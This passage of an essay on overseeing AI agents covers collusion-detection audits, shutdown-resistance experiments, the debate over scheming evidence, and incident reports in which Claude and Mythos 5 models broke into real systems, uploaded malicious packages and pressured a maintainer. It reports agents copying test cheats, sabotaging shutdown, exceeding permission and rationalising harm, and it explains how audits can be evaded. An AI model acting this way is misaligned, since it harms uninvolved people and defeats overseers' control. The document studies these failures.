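This falls well short of the agreement that antitrust law requires. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference (53 of 84 cheated with it and 54 without), though it should have encouraged the agents if they had wanted assurance from each other. They seem to have learned how to cheat and got the impression that it was allowed. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172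 agents who then saw them cheated anyway, presumably because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test.

An overseer who can rerun a group of agents can often separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared instructions | Reword one agent's instructions | That agent behaves differently |
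| Shared data | Give one agent data from another source | That agent behaves differently |
| Shared model | Run the agents where they can't observe each other | They still behave alike |
| Imitation | Hide the other agents' work | The behaviour stops spreading |
| Tacit collusion | Let an agent learn that its rival never responds to price cuts | The agent starts to undercut |
| Agreement | Block the agents' messages before they settle on a plan | The coordination never forms |

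Several causes can operate at once, as they did in Vaid's teams, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. But the remedy often depends on the cause. Punishing the agents' owners for a conspiracy would not have corrected the misleading sentence or the faulty tests, but whoever ran the system could have fixed both.

The overseer also doesn't need to know the cause before taking a minor precaution such as a warning. In one of Vaid's experiments, where nothing was marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when an honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 when there were two warnings. A mistaken warning does very little harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify one. But the warning has to come early. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was unmarked.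 The agents had no agreement to cheat, so an overseer who required proof of one would never have acted.

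## Statistical tests that can clear or condemn an algorithm

Researchers can rerun an experiment with one thing changed, but an overseer of a real market usually has only records of what the firms did. The overseer can still use those records to detect a firm that keeps passing up easy profits, which a competitive firm has little reason to do. Several statistical tests build on this idea, but they require different records and protect against different mistakes.

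### Safe tests

Economists have searched bidding records for cartels since at least the early 1990s, and competition agencies in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States now use software to flag suspicious bids for public contracts. Some screens make strong assumptions about honest firms. One, which looks for bids that move together too closely, assumes that honest firms' costs are unrelated. But if steel becomes scarce, honest builders will all bid more, and an overseer who hasn't allowed for the price of steel may mistake them for a cartel.

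A safe test is one that competitive firms almost always pass, given enough data, whatever their costs and knowledge of each other. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2021), Chassang, Kawai and colleagues developed such tests using about 85,000 Japanese public works auctions, in which the lowest bid won. They noticed that losing bids were rarely close to the winning bid.

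To see why that is suspicious, suppose a builder bids $100,000 in each of 1,000 auctions and wins 200. The records show that if it had bid 2% more every time, it would still have won 199, because the next bid was nearly always well above its own. Its income would have risen from $20 million to almost $20.3 million, and it would have had one job fewer to do. A competitive firm would have raised its bids. The test therefore requires that

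*number of wins × actual bid ≥ number of wins at a higher bid × higher bid*

The overseer doesn't need to know the builder's costs. Bidding higher can't win the builder more jobs, and no job has a negative cost, so if bidding higher raises income, it also raises profit. The builder passes only if bidding 2% more would lose it at least four of its 200 jobs.

Auctions suit this test because rivals' bids show what would have happened at a different price. In Japan the bids become public, so an outsider can run the test without the firms' help.

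A competitive builder doesn't know its rivals' bids in advance, so it will sometimes find that it asked for too much or could have asked for more, but these surprises average out. Chassang and colleagues give a cautious bound on how fast this happens. If no auction has more than twenty bidders, about 370,000 bids are enough to be 95% sure that a measured win rate is within two percentage points of what the firms expected on average. Their national data contain roughly 770,000 bids, but their city data contain only about 53,000. They also use sharper approximations that need fewer bids.

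The guarantee holds only if firms find out afterwards how the others bid, so they can correct their expectations. The overseer must also select auctions using only facts the bidder knew beforehand. It can't pick out auctions in which rivals happened to bid high, because any firm would look too timid in those. Finally, winning one contract must not change the cost of the next, as it would if a firm learned on the job or ran out of workers.

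The same records can test whether firms would have gained by cutting prices. In the city auctions, bidding 2% less would have won firms about four and a half times as many contracts. The lower bids would have raised profits unless the work cost more than about 97% of the original bid. This version of the test is therefore only as reliable as its assumption about profit margins.

The gap tends to appear alongside other signs of collusion. For example, it is wider where bids are high. The Japan Fair Trade Commission investigated four groups of firms in the national data: suppliers of traffic signs, bridge structures, concrete and floodgates. After the investigation began, the gap disappeared in every group except the concrete firms, which initially denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding.

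Some suspicious patterns could come from differences in cost. Firms that take turns winning may be a cartel, or each may bid less aggressively when it already has plenty of work. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) separates these explanations by looking at auctions where the winning and losing bids were very close. If firms are competing, which of two nearly equal bids wins is close to random, so the winner shouldn't tend to be the firm that has waited longer for a contract.

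### What failing and passing a safe test prove

Chassang and Ortner think that a failed safe test might persuade a judge to open discovery. Honest firms almost never fail such a test, which addresses the worry in *Twombly* about the cost of weak suits. A failure is also simple to explain. They quote a 2009 assessment that complex economic analysis had succeeded in few appeals, if any, in the United States or Europe. A judge may find it easier to accept that a builder could have charged more and repeatedly chose not to than to accept such an analysis.

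A plaintiff who shows that firms' behavior was not competitive would still have to prove an agreement, because firms engaged in tacit collusion can also fail the test, as can a firm that has simply misjudged its rivals. In sealed-bid auctions, an agreement is fairly easy to infer from a failed test, because firms that can't see each other's bids would find it hard to avoid beating the chosen winner's bid without communicating. The inference is much harder for pricing agents that can watch each other's prices all day.

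Passing is weaker evidence of innocence than failing is of guilt, because the test is designed to resolve every doubt in the firm's favor. Firms can also learn to pass. Kawai and Nakabayashi compared firms targeted by an intervention with a control group. After the intervention, the targeted firms passed a test for bid-rigging, but the evidence suggested that they were still colluding and had changed their bids to hide it.

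A cartel could fill a suspicious gap just above the winning bid by telling one loser to bid there, but that loser could then win the contract by cutting its bid slightly. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) studies cartels that adapt to the test. One worry about screening is that a cartel could keep members in line by threatening to make any firm that breaks ranks look guilty. With a safe test the threat doesn't work, because a firm that leaves the cartel and competes will pass. The paper concludes that safe tests don't hurt competitive industries or create new ways to collude, and that in some settings they make all collusion unworkable. An overseer can therefore use a failed test as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't treat a pass as clearance.

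### Regret audits

Shops, hotels and landlords don't hold auctions, so nobody can look up what they would have sold at another price. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that the seller's own algorithm collect this information. The seller would then have to show from its records that no systematic change in its prices would have earned it much more.

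Their measure is calibrated regret, also called swap regret. The auditor considers every rule of the form "whenever you charged this price, charge that one instead", with a separate replacement for each price. Calibrated regret is the average extra profit per round under the best such rule:

*R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]*

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *pₜ* is the price in round *t*, and *σ* is the replacement rule. *uₜ(p)* is the profit that price *p* would have earned in round *t*, which is (*p* − cost) × sales at *p*.

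Suppose one of the hardware shops charges $120 for the drill in 60 ordinary weeks and sells 10 a week. In 40 quiet weeks it charges $100 and sells 20 a week. In either kind of week, the shop would sell one more drill for each dollar it cut from the price and one fewer for each dollar it added. The regret depends on what the drill costs the shop.

| If the drill costs | Gain in an ordinary week | Gain in a quiet week | Average regret per week |
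|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $225, by charging $105 | $0 | $135 |
| $98 | $36, by charging $114 | $81, by charging $109 | $54 |
| $110 | $0 | $225, by charging $115 | $90 |

An auditor who doesn't know the shop's cost uses the figure in a permitted range that gives the lowest regret. Here that figure is $98, which still leaves $54 of regret because no single cost justifies both prices. A cost of $110 would justify charging $120 in ordinary weeks, but it would also mean the shop sold at a loss in quiet weeks.

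The calculation takes the rival's actual prices as given, so a shop that stayed at $120 for fear of a price war has regret even if the fear was justified. The audit can catch tacit collusion without determining whether there was an agreement, which goes further than American courts do now. The Q-learning programs that keep prices high by a shared mistake would also fail the audit.

Auditors need to test a separate replacement for each price because a weaker test, which compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned, misses some collusion. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose customers value each product at between 0 and 1. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, both sellers charge 0.66, except that the first can recognise customers who won't pay much and offers them 0.30. The first seller's profit averages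 0.178 per customer, and the best single price would have earned it 0.177, so it passes the weaker test. But if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have made 0.191.

### How a seller proves it

An auditor can't see how many drills a shop would have sold at a price it didn't charge. In the 2024 design, the algorithm draws each price at random and records the probabilities, the price it drew and the resulting sales. Suppose the algorithm has a 5% chance of drawing $105 each week, and the shop sells 25 drills in a week at that price. The auditor counts 25 ÷ 0.05 = 500 drills for each week at $105 and none for the other weeks. Over many weeks, these counts average about 25, the correct weekly sales at $105.

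The seller passes the audit if its estimated regret plus an error margin is no more than twice a target. The audit in effect presumes non-compliance, because the margin is large when the records contain little data, so a seller that discloses little will fail. At 95% confidence, a seller with regret of at least twice the target has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a seller whose regret is below the target has at least a 95% chance of passing once it has enough data.

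The number of rounds that is enough is

*2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × highest price ÷ target regret)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²*

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *α* is the permitted chance of error and *π* is the smallest probability the seller gives to any price. With ten prices, a target of 5% of the highest price, 95% confidence and at least a 5% chance for each price, the formula gives about 290 million rounds. A marketplace that makes a million pricing decisions a day would get there in ten months. A hardware shop that sets one price a week would need more than five million years. Because the error margin is part of the pass mark, even a shop with no regret at all would need a quarter of that.

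Random prices also cost the seller money. If each of ten prices must have at least a 5% chance of being chosen, these minimums account for half of all decisions. Lowering the minimum to 1% cuts this share to a tenth of decisions, but raises the required number of rounds to nearly seven billion.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that every price have some chance of being chosen, since a seller may have good reasons to avoid certain prices or may just prefer $2.99 to $3.00. For a price the seller never tries, the auditor assumes the highest sales the evidence allows, which is the amount sold at the nearest lower price the seller did try. If a seller tries $2.99 but never $3.00, this assumption adds at most a cent per sale to the auditor's estimate of the profit it missed. A seller that tries only $2 and $3 could look much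 worse than it is, because the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at $2.98 as at $2.

This reduces false positives without letting more bad sellers through. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient in the long run and still reliably fail sellers whose regret stays high. They say explicitly that the seller is responsible for supplying enough information to show that it is competitive. That is reasonable for a large online marketplace, which can log everything cheaply, but it would amount to a ban on pricing software for a small shop. According to the 2025 paper, the method is better suited to markets with frequent sales and a lot of data.

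An overseer could apply the rule less strictly by considering why a seller failed the test. High estimated regret with a small margin of error is evidence against the seller. Low estimated regret with a large margin justifies collecting more data but is weak grounds for a fine.

### What "plausible non-collusion" leaves open

A seller that passes has shown "plausible non-collusion", meaning that its prices make sense for a competitive firm with some permitted cost. The seller's real cost may be lower than that. If the hardware shop had charged $115 in quiet weeks, a cost of $110 would explain all its prices, and it would pass even if it paid only $80 for the drill.

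Sellers can pass in this way without trying to. In the 2025 paper's simulations, two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but fell to about 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would therefore fail at its true cost but pass if the auditor allowed for the higher one. The overseer can narrow the range of possible costs by asking for invoices or by requiring the software to log the cost the seller entered.

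The audit also assesses how an algorithm behaved, not everything it could do. Suppose a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or an honest one, and the honest one comes up. Hartline and colleagues would clear the seller because its customers paid competitive prices. But an overseer can't safely assume from that result that the software will behave the same way next year or in another shop.

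An honest seller can fail the test because its software is bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues consider this a minor problem because good algorithms are easy to obtain and a firm has no sensible reason to use one that loses money. Their argument is stronger for established pricing algorithms than for language-model agents, some of which set prices too high even without a competitor.

Despite these limits, some researchers support making the audit a general rule. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends requiring sellers' calibrated regret to shrink towards zero over time. If every seller meets this standard, prices settle into a pattern in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices, and the regulator never has to read the code. Chassang and Ortner would build the standard into the software, using a "pricing wrapper" to override an agent's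 price when the record shows that another would earn more. Both guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody yet knows how long that is in ordinary markets.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, also criticise laws that try to stop algorithms from exchanging information. They prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, sellers that learn well can't guarantee that their prices won't carry useful information about each other. Banning all such information would therefore effectively prohibit learning. The proof relies on particular constructed games, and they acknowledge that learning algorithms reach ordinary competitive outcomes in some pricing games. The result is a good argument against demanding complete independence everywhere, but a weaker one against California's AB 325,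 which they criticise, because that law's new offence depends on coercion.

### Coordination that no single record reveals

Two firms could each pass a test of their own prices and still be coordinating. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid, and the bidders coordinate only through how their bids move together.

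Suppose two bidders each bid somewhere between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same amount, the higher bid averages 1/2, so the seller earns a quarter less. If they bid in opposite directions, with one at 0.8 when the other is at 0.2, the higher bid averages 3/4. Taking turns to bid high, which people might expect of a cartel, would therefore help the seller.

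Each bidder's own record looks the same in all three cases, so a test that uses only one bidder's record can't distinguish a conspirator from an honest bidder. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders, it will also flag 5% of conspirators. Its power equals its false-positive rate however much data is used, so a flag is no evidence either way.

The bidders can coordinate without exchanging messages during the auctions. They could share a secret key that lets them both derive the same random figure from each auction's public number. They could also run on the same model and react similarly to the same public data, perhaps without either firm knowing.

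The result holds only if the shared signal is new in each round. If the signal persists, each bidder's bids will drift with it, and a test of one bidder's record can detect the drift. Coordination also doesn't always raise profit. When Xu and colleagues added a third bidder who always bid 0.9, coordination cut the pair's combined profit from 0.0093 to 0.0050 because the pair won less often. In simulations where every bidder's bids varied unpredictably, the coordinating group gained in each case the researchers tried.

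In the simulations, comparing both firms' records detected the conspirators every time once there was enough data. But a firm can't supply its rival's records, so it can't clear itself of this suspicion on its own. The evidence has to come from the auction house or from an overseer with the power to collect it.

### How much language models move together

Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 20 language models from 19 developers. They gave each model three prompts, which made 60 agents, and had them bid in 200 rounds at each of five temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). They then removed the part of each bid that an auditor could predict from the order's public details, and measured the correlation between the remainders.

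At a temperature of 0.3, the correlation between agents on the same model was +0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.078. Between agents on different models, it was +0.0001. The correlation also varied by developer, from −0.05 to +0.17. An auditor who saw only two of the six order details would have measured +0.110 for agents on the same model and +0.023 for agents on different models, and might have suspected unrelated models of coordinating.

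These figures support the idea that a shared model can link bidders, but the link is weak. A correlation of 0.053 means that one agent's unexplained bids account for about 0.3% of the variation in the other's. With the most thorough auditor, the interval excluded zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. The correlation tended to fall as temperature rose, from +0.070 at zero to −0.004 at the highest setting, so an overseer might one day weaken the link by requiring more randomness. Xu and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the mechanism exists and do not estimate the money involved.

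### When honest bidders already look like conspirators

In theory, an overseer could detect even a weak link by collecting more data. Xu and colleagues tested this on Ethereum, a blockchain where companies called builders assemble batches of transactions and bid to have them added. Their data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

The builders' unexplained bids were already strongly correlated. To wrongly flag at most 5% of the pairs it treats as honest, a screen would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of +0.50 to +0.81, depending on how the researchers removed related bidders. More data barely lowered this threshold. Among 55 pairs with long shared records, using thirty times as many rounds cut the correlation that chance alone could produce from 0.153 to 0.028, but the observed threshold fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

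Part of the reason is that one company may lawfully run several bidders. Five pairs of bidders had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other. A conspiracy would look the same, so a screen would flag these pairs first, but each pair belonged to a single operator. Meanwhile, five real conspirators at the lower floor of +0.50 could take about 4.6% of the sellers' income without standing out.

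The floor may be too high, because Xu and colleagues treat as honest any pair that nobody has linked to a common owner, and hidden conspirators among those pairs would make honest bidders look more alike than they are. The lower figure also depends on an assumption that builders who submit bids at the same moments share equipment. And since these builders don't run language models, the Ethereum data can't show how strongly honest AI agents would move together in the same market.

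### Does the problem extend to regret audits?

Xu and colleagues argue that regret audits would miss this coordination too, but for a different reason and under more conditions. Bidders who follow a shared signal don't respond to it in the most profitable way, so they have some regret. But honest bidders also have regret if their bids vary randomly in ways that don't help them. In one simulation, honest bidders had regret of 0.0084, while a pair that coordinated almost perfectly had about 0.0016. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would pass the coordinating pair more easily.

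This requires the honest bidders' unexplained variation to be noise. If it instead reflects private information that they use well, they have little regret, and a strict audit could pass the honest bidders and fail the conspirators. On Ethereum, public data left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained. Xu and colleagues say this makes the noise explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. They also have only simulations, not a general proof, to support the claim that coordination never raises regret above the honest level.

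The result of an audit also depends on how much regret the auditor allows. Hartline and colleagues want regret to shrink towards zero. Xu and colleagues prove that bidders who coordinate profitably in this way while keeping their own bids looking normal must have some regret, so an audit that required zero regret would catch them. It would also fail every honest bidder whose bids are noisy, so the overseer must again choose between false positives and false negatives.

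| Test | Records needed | Who supplies them | Mistake it is designed to keep rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe test | All firms' bids | The auctioneer, or anyone if the bids are public | Failing a competitive firm |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and pricing probabilities | The seller | Passing a seller that could easily have earned more |
| Correlation screen | At least two firms' bids, and the public data that help explain them | The auctioneer or the overseer | Flagging an honest pair, if the overseer knows how honest pairs behave |

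### Counting decision-makers instead

Lawful shared ownership and conspiracy can produce the same pattern, so Xu and colleagues would have the overseer ask how many independent decision-makers the market contains, which is an easier question. A correlation of 0.99 between two bidders is good evidence that they aren't acting separately, even though it is poor evidence of a crime.

The answer can change how concentrated a market appears. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Xu and colleagues calculated the index for one day of Ethereum auctions, using each bidder's share of the leading bids.

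| How the overseer counts | Number of bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bidding identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| Identities with a known common operator together | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Also grouping identities that bid alike | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A market that seems to have fifteen competitors may behave more like one with four. The overseer can act on this without accusing anyone, for example by making it easier for new bidders to enter or by reviewing mergers more closely.

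Counting also produces errors. Correlation identified 96% of the pairs known to share an operator and wrongly grouped about 5% of the others, but the known pairs came from only six operators on a single day. Grouping by behaviour alone could also split one operator's identities or merge two operators, so it works best alongside ownership records. Being wrongly grouped with a rival would matter little to a firm if the overseer only requested its ownership records, but much more if the overseer used the count to block a merger.

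For AI agents, the overseer would also have to decide how far to treat two firms that share a model as one. At a correlation of 0.053, the firms are still almost entirely separate bidders, and treating them as one would greatly overstate concentration. The overseer could ask firms which model they use and measure the correlation in that market, since it may be quite different for agents that also share prompts, data and a supplier.

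## Deciding whether a model's suspicious act has an innocent explanation

Statistical audits need a long record of prices or bids. When a model does one alarming thing, an overseer may have only a transcript, though the overseer can usually run the model again.

Suppose a company leaves an AI agent to repair its billing system overnight. Halfway through, the agent receives a message that the server will shut down in ten minutes. It deletes the shutdown script, finishes the repair and reports that the job is done. The engineer who reads the log in the morning can think of five explanations for the deletion.

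The agent may have misread its instructions, because someone told it to finish by morning and nobody told it that a shutdown order comes first. It may have treated the shutdown order as part of a test, since developers often put models through staged emergencies. It may have imitated its training text, which includes many stories about computers that resist being switched off. It may have carelessly continued the task after noting the shutdown order in its reasoning. Or it may have had a hidden aim, such as staying switched on, which would lead it to resist even with no work left.

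Words like "aim" and "belief" are shorthand here for patterns in what a model writes and does. The engineer can find out what changes the model's behaviour by rerunning the night's work with one thing different, without settling whether the model really has beliefs.

| Explanation | What to change in the rerun | Result that would support it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | State which instruction has priority | The agent accepts the shutdown | Clearer instructions |
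| Took it for a test | Add strong evidence that the server is real | The agent accepts the shutdown | Training to act as if the situation may be real |
| Imitated training text | Keep the conflict but make the wording dull | The resistance mostly disappears | Different training data |
| Pursued the task carelessly | Let the agent abandon the task without penalty | The agent stops | Training that rewards stopping, and human approval for risky steps |
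| Hidden aim | Order the shutdown after the work is finished | The agent still resists | Tight restrictions, or a different model |

The engineer can also read the agent's written reasoning and check whether the agent hid anything. An agent that mentions the deleted script in its report is less worrying than one that edits the log. A rerun doesn't rely on the agent's own account, though the agent may behave differently if it recognises the rerun as a test.

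### The shutdown reports

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. According to *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

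The idea that models were developing a "survival drive" soon reached the press. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test of this idea. The researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of five conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately, so a run failed if the model first saved its answers or looked through the files.

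| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown order comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

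Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. Some of the apparent resistance was an attempt to obey, because the model sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking that was how to accept a shutdown. The researchers therefore also told it to keep asking for problems, so the rise from 84% to 100% reflects two changes.

The last two conditions best distinguish between the explanations. A model with a drive to survive should resist harder when it learns that someone will wipe it, and should still resist once its work is done. The threat of replacement also makes the scene more like science fiction, so the result counts against imitation as well as a survival drive. The clarified instructions ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini as well, in 500 runs.

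Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is strong evidence against a common survival drive, but it can't exclude a rare one. If Gemini resisted in one run in 100 on average, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 23,000. If it resisted in one run in 1,000, the chance would be 37%. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation is possible and concludes that this environment is too noisy to measure it.

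Ambiguous instructions explain Gemini's behaviour well but Grok 4's rather badly. Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Clearer instructions usually reduced shutdown resistance, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under a prompt that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it worked less well than theirs.

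An innocent explanation that holds in one experiment can also fail in a different one. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes another Google DeepMind study, in which sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when researchers removed language stressing the goal's importance from the prompts. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language and still saw Gemini 3 Flash disable the shutdown mechanism for another model with which it had a friendly history.

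A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a deeper objection. People who worry about advanced AI have long expected machines to resist shutdown, because almost any task is easier to complete if the machine keeps running. On this view, a model that resists shutdown just to finish its maths is an example of the danger, and developers can't write a special instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that the experiment shows only that the models followed a particular instruction, and gives no sign that they generally try to stay on. The researcher is right about what the experiment shows, but the commenter is right that a task-driven agent can still be dangerous, since the company with the billing system has a server that wouldn't shut down, whatever the reason.

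### Should claims of scheming meet a stricter standard?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want, is repeating the mistakes of early ape-language research. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was a sixteen-sign request for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

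The paper finds four similar weaknesses in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and exaggerated language. In one much-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. Another study described models as "strategically" giving wrong answers, but researchers had instructed them to, and any obedient model would have done the same. The paper accepts stronger evidence that o3 cheated at chess by rewriting the board in 74% of games, but objects that the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

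When a model wavers over a shutdown, Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story. A researcher could tell the model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it does over a shutdown, the wavering is probably just how it handles contradictory instructions.

If scheming might be catastrophic, perhaps researchers should accept weaker evidence and take precautions before it is too late, rather than wait for such controls. Summerfield and colleagues answer that people who let the stakes influence how they read the evidence are prone to groupthink, and that weak studies damage the field's credibility. They concede that models change every few months, so a study with every possible control may be finished too late to matter, but they think researchers have favoured speed too much.

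The threshold formula shows how both sides can be right. The stakes should affect how likely danger must be before an overseer acts, but not the overseer's estimate of that likelihood. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a hidden aim at 10%, and proper experiments would take six weeks. Having a person approve the agent's changes to servers during that time would waste $50,000 if the agent is harmless and avert a $2 million loss if it isn't, so the threshold is 2.4%. Replacing the agent in every office would waste $20 million if it is harmless and avert a $5 million loss if it isn't, so the threshold is 80%. Because 10% falls between the two thresholds, the company should require approval today and wait for the experiments before deciding whether to replace the agent.

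Demanding better evidence is therefore harmful mainly when people treat it as a reason to do nothing in the meantime. The paper doesn't justify doing nothing, because it concludes that the studies are too weak to support strong claims "either way". Weak evidence of scheming doesn't clear the model, and it leaves a suspicion roughly as strong as it was before the study.

### Four intrusions with a partial excuse

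In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. A later search found a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on.

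The models therefore had a genuine excuse, and Anthropic largely accepted it at first, calling the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning often described the internet as simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and judged the behaviour misaligned. It admitted that it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

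The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that examine new packages. The model then used login details that one of these systems leaked to enter a firm's live database. In its reasoning, the model usually treated these events as a simulation, and Anthropic tested that explanation in several ways.

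When the investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. The investigators then reran the moment when the model committed to its plan, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the clearer signs.

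If a sincere mistake had caused the attack, the attacks should have become rarer as the mistake became harder to make. Instead, the model behaved the same way even as its stated belief changed, so the belief can't have influenced its behaviour much. The belief did have some effect, because when a line in the transcript stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

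Another experiment suggests that the model was pursuing the task carelessly, because the limits affected it less the longer it had been working on its plan. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it.

The same excuse can be stronger for one model than for another. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and its reasoning acknowledged that the site was real. It acted against the company in 69% of reruns, and in 67% when given extra evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read pages. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's main mistake was assuming it had permission, which it had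 hardly ever questioned.

An internal research model looked better still because it stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Yet when Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs, so an overseer who read only the original transcript would have thought it much more cautious than it was. But when new instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command to give up didn't work.

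### Why the excuse did not settle the matter

The instructions excuse a model for starting an attack, but not for disregarding contrary evidence over a run that lasted ten hours or more. A sincere belief that the target wasn't real would not have been enough either, because the model also had to consider what would happen if it was wrong. When investigators interrupted a copy of Mythos 5's run and asked how likely it was that the target was real, one answer was 5%. At those odds, going ahead makes sense only if the harm of breaking into a stranger's company would be less than 19 times the benefit of a better test score.

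When the investigators pressed this copy to explain why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% without any new evidence. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is already doing. The term refers here to a measurable gap between how a model interprets evidence during a task and how it interprets the same evidence outside one, although it sounds like the mentalistic language that Summerfield and colleagues warn against.

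The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gap in a separate incident in July 2026. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

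In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the case in a simulation, adding up to sixteen pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm and was outside the exercise. With all sixteen, it still attacked in every run. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked after the added information led them to say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

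The models' mistakes were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use these assistants keep the same file, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. If the models had been honestly confused, they should have made at least some errors in the other direction.

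These experiments have limits. Most of them continue a transcript in which the model has already chosen a dangerous course, which may make the model more likely to persist. Other language models graded much of the output. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though the company has given METR, an independent group that also reviews companies' risk claims, access to the transcripts and to its employees.

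### Intent for blame, risk for restriction

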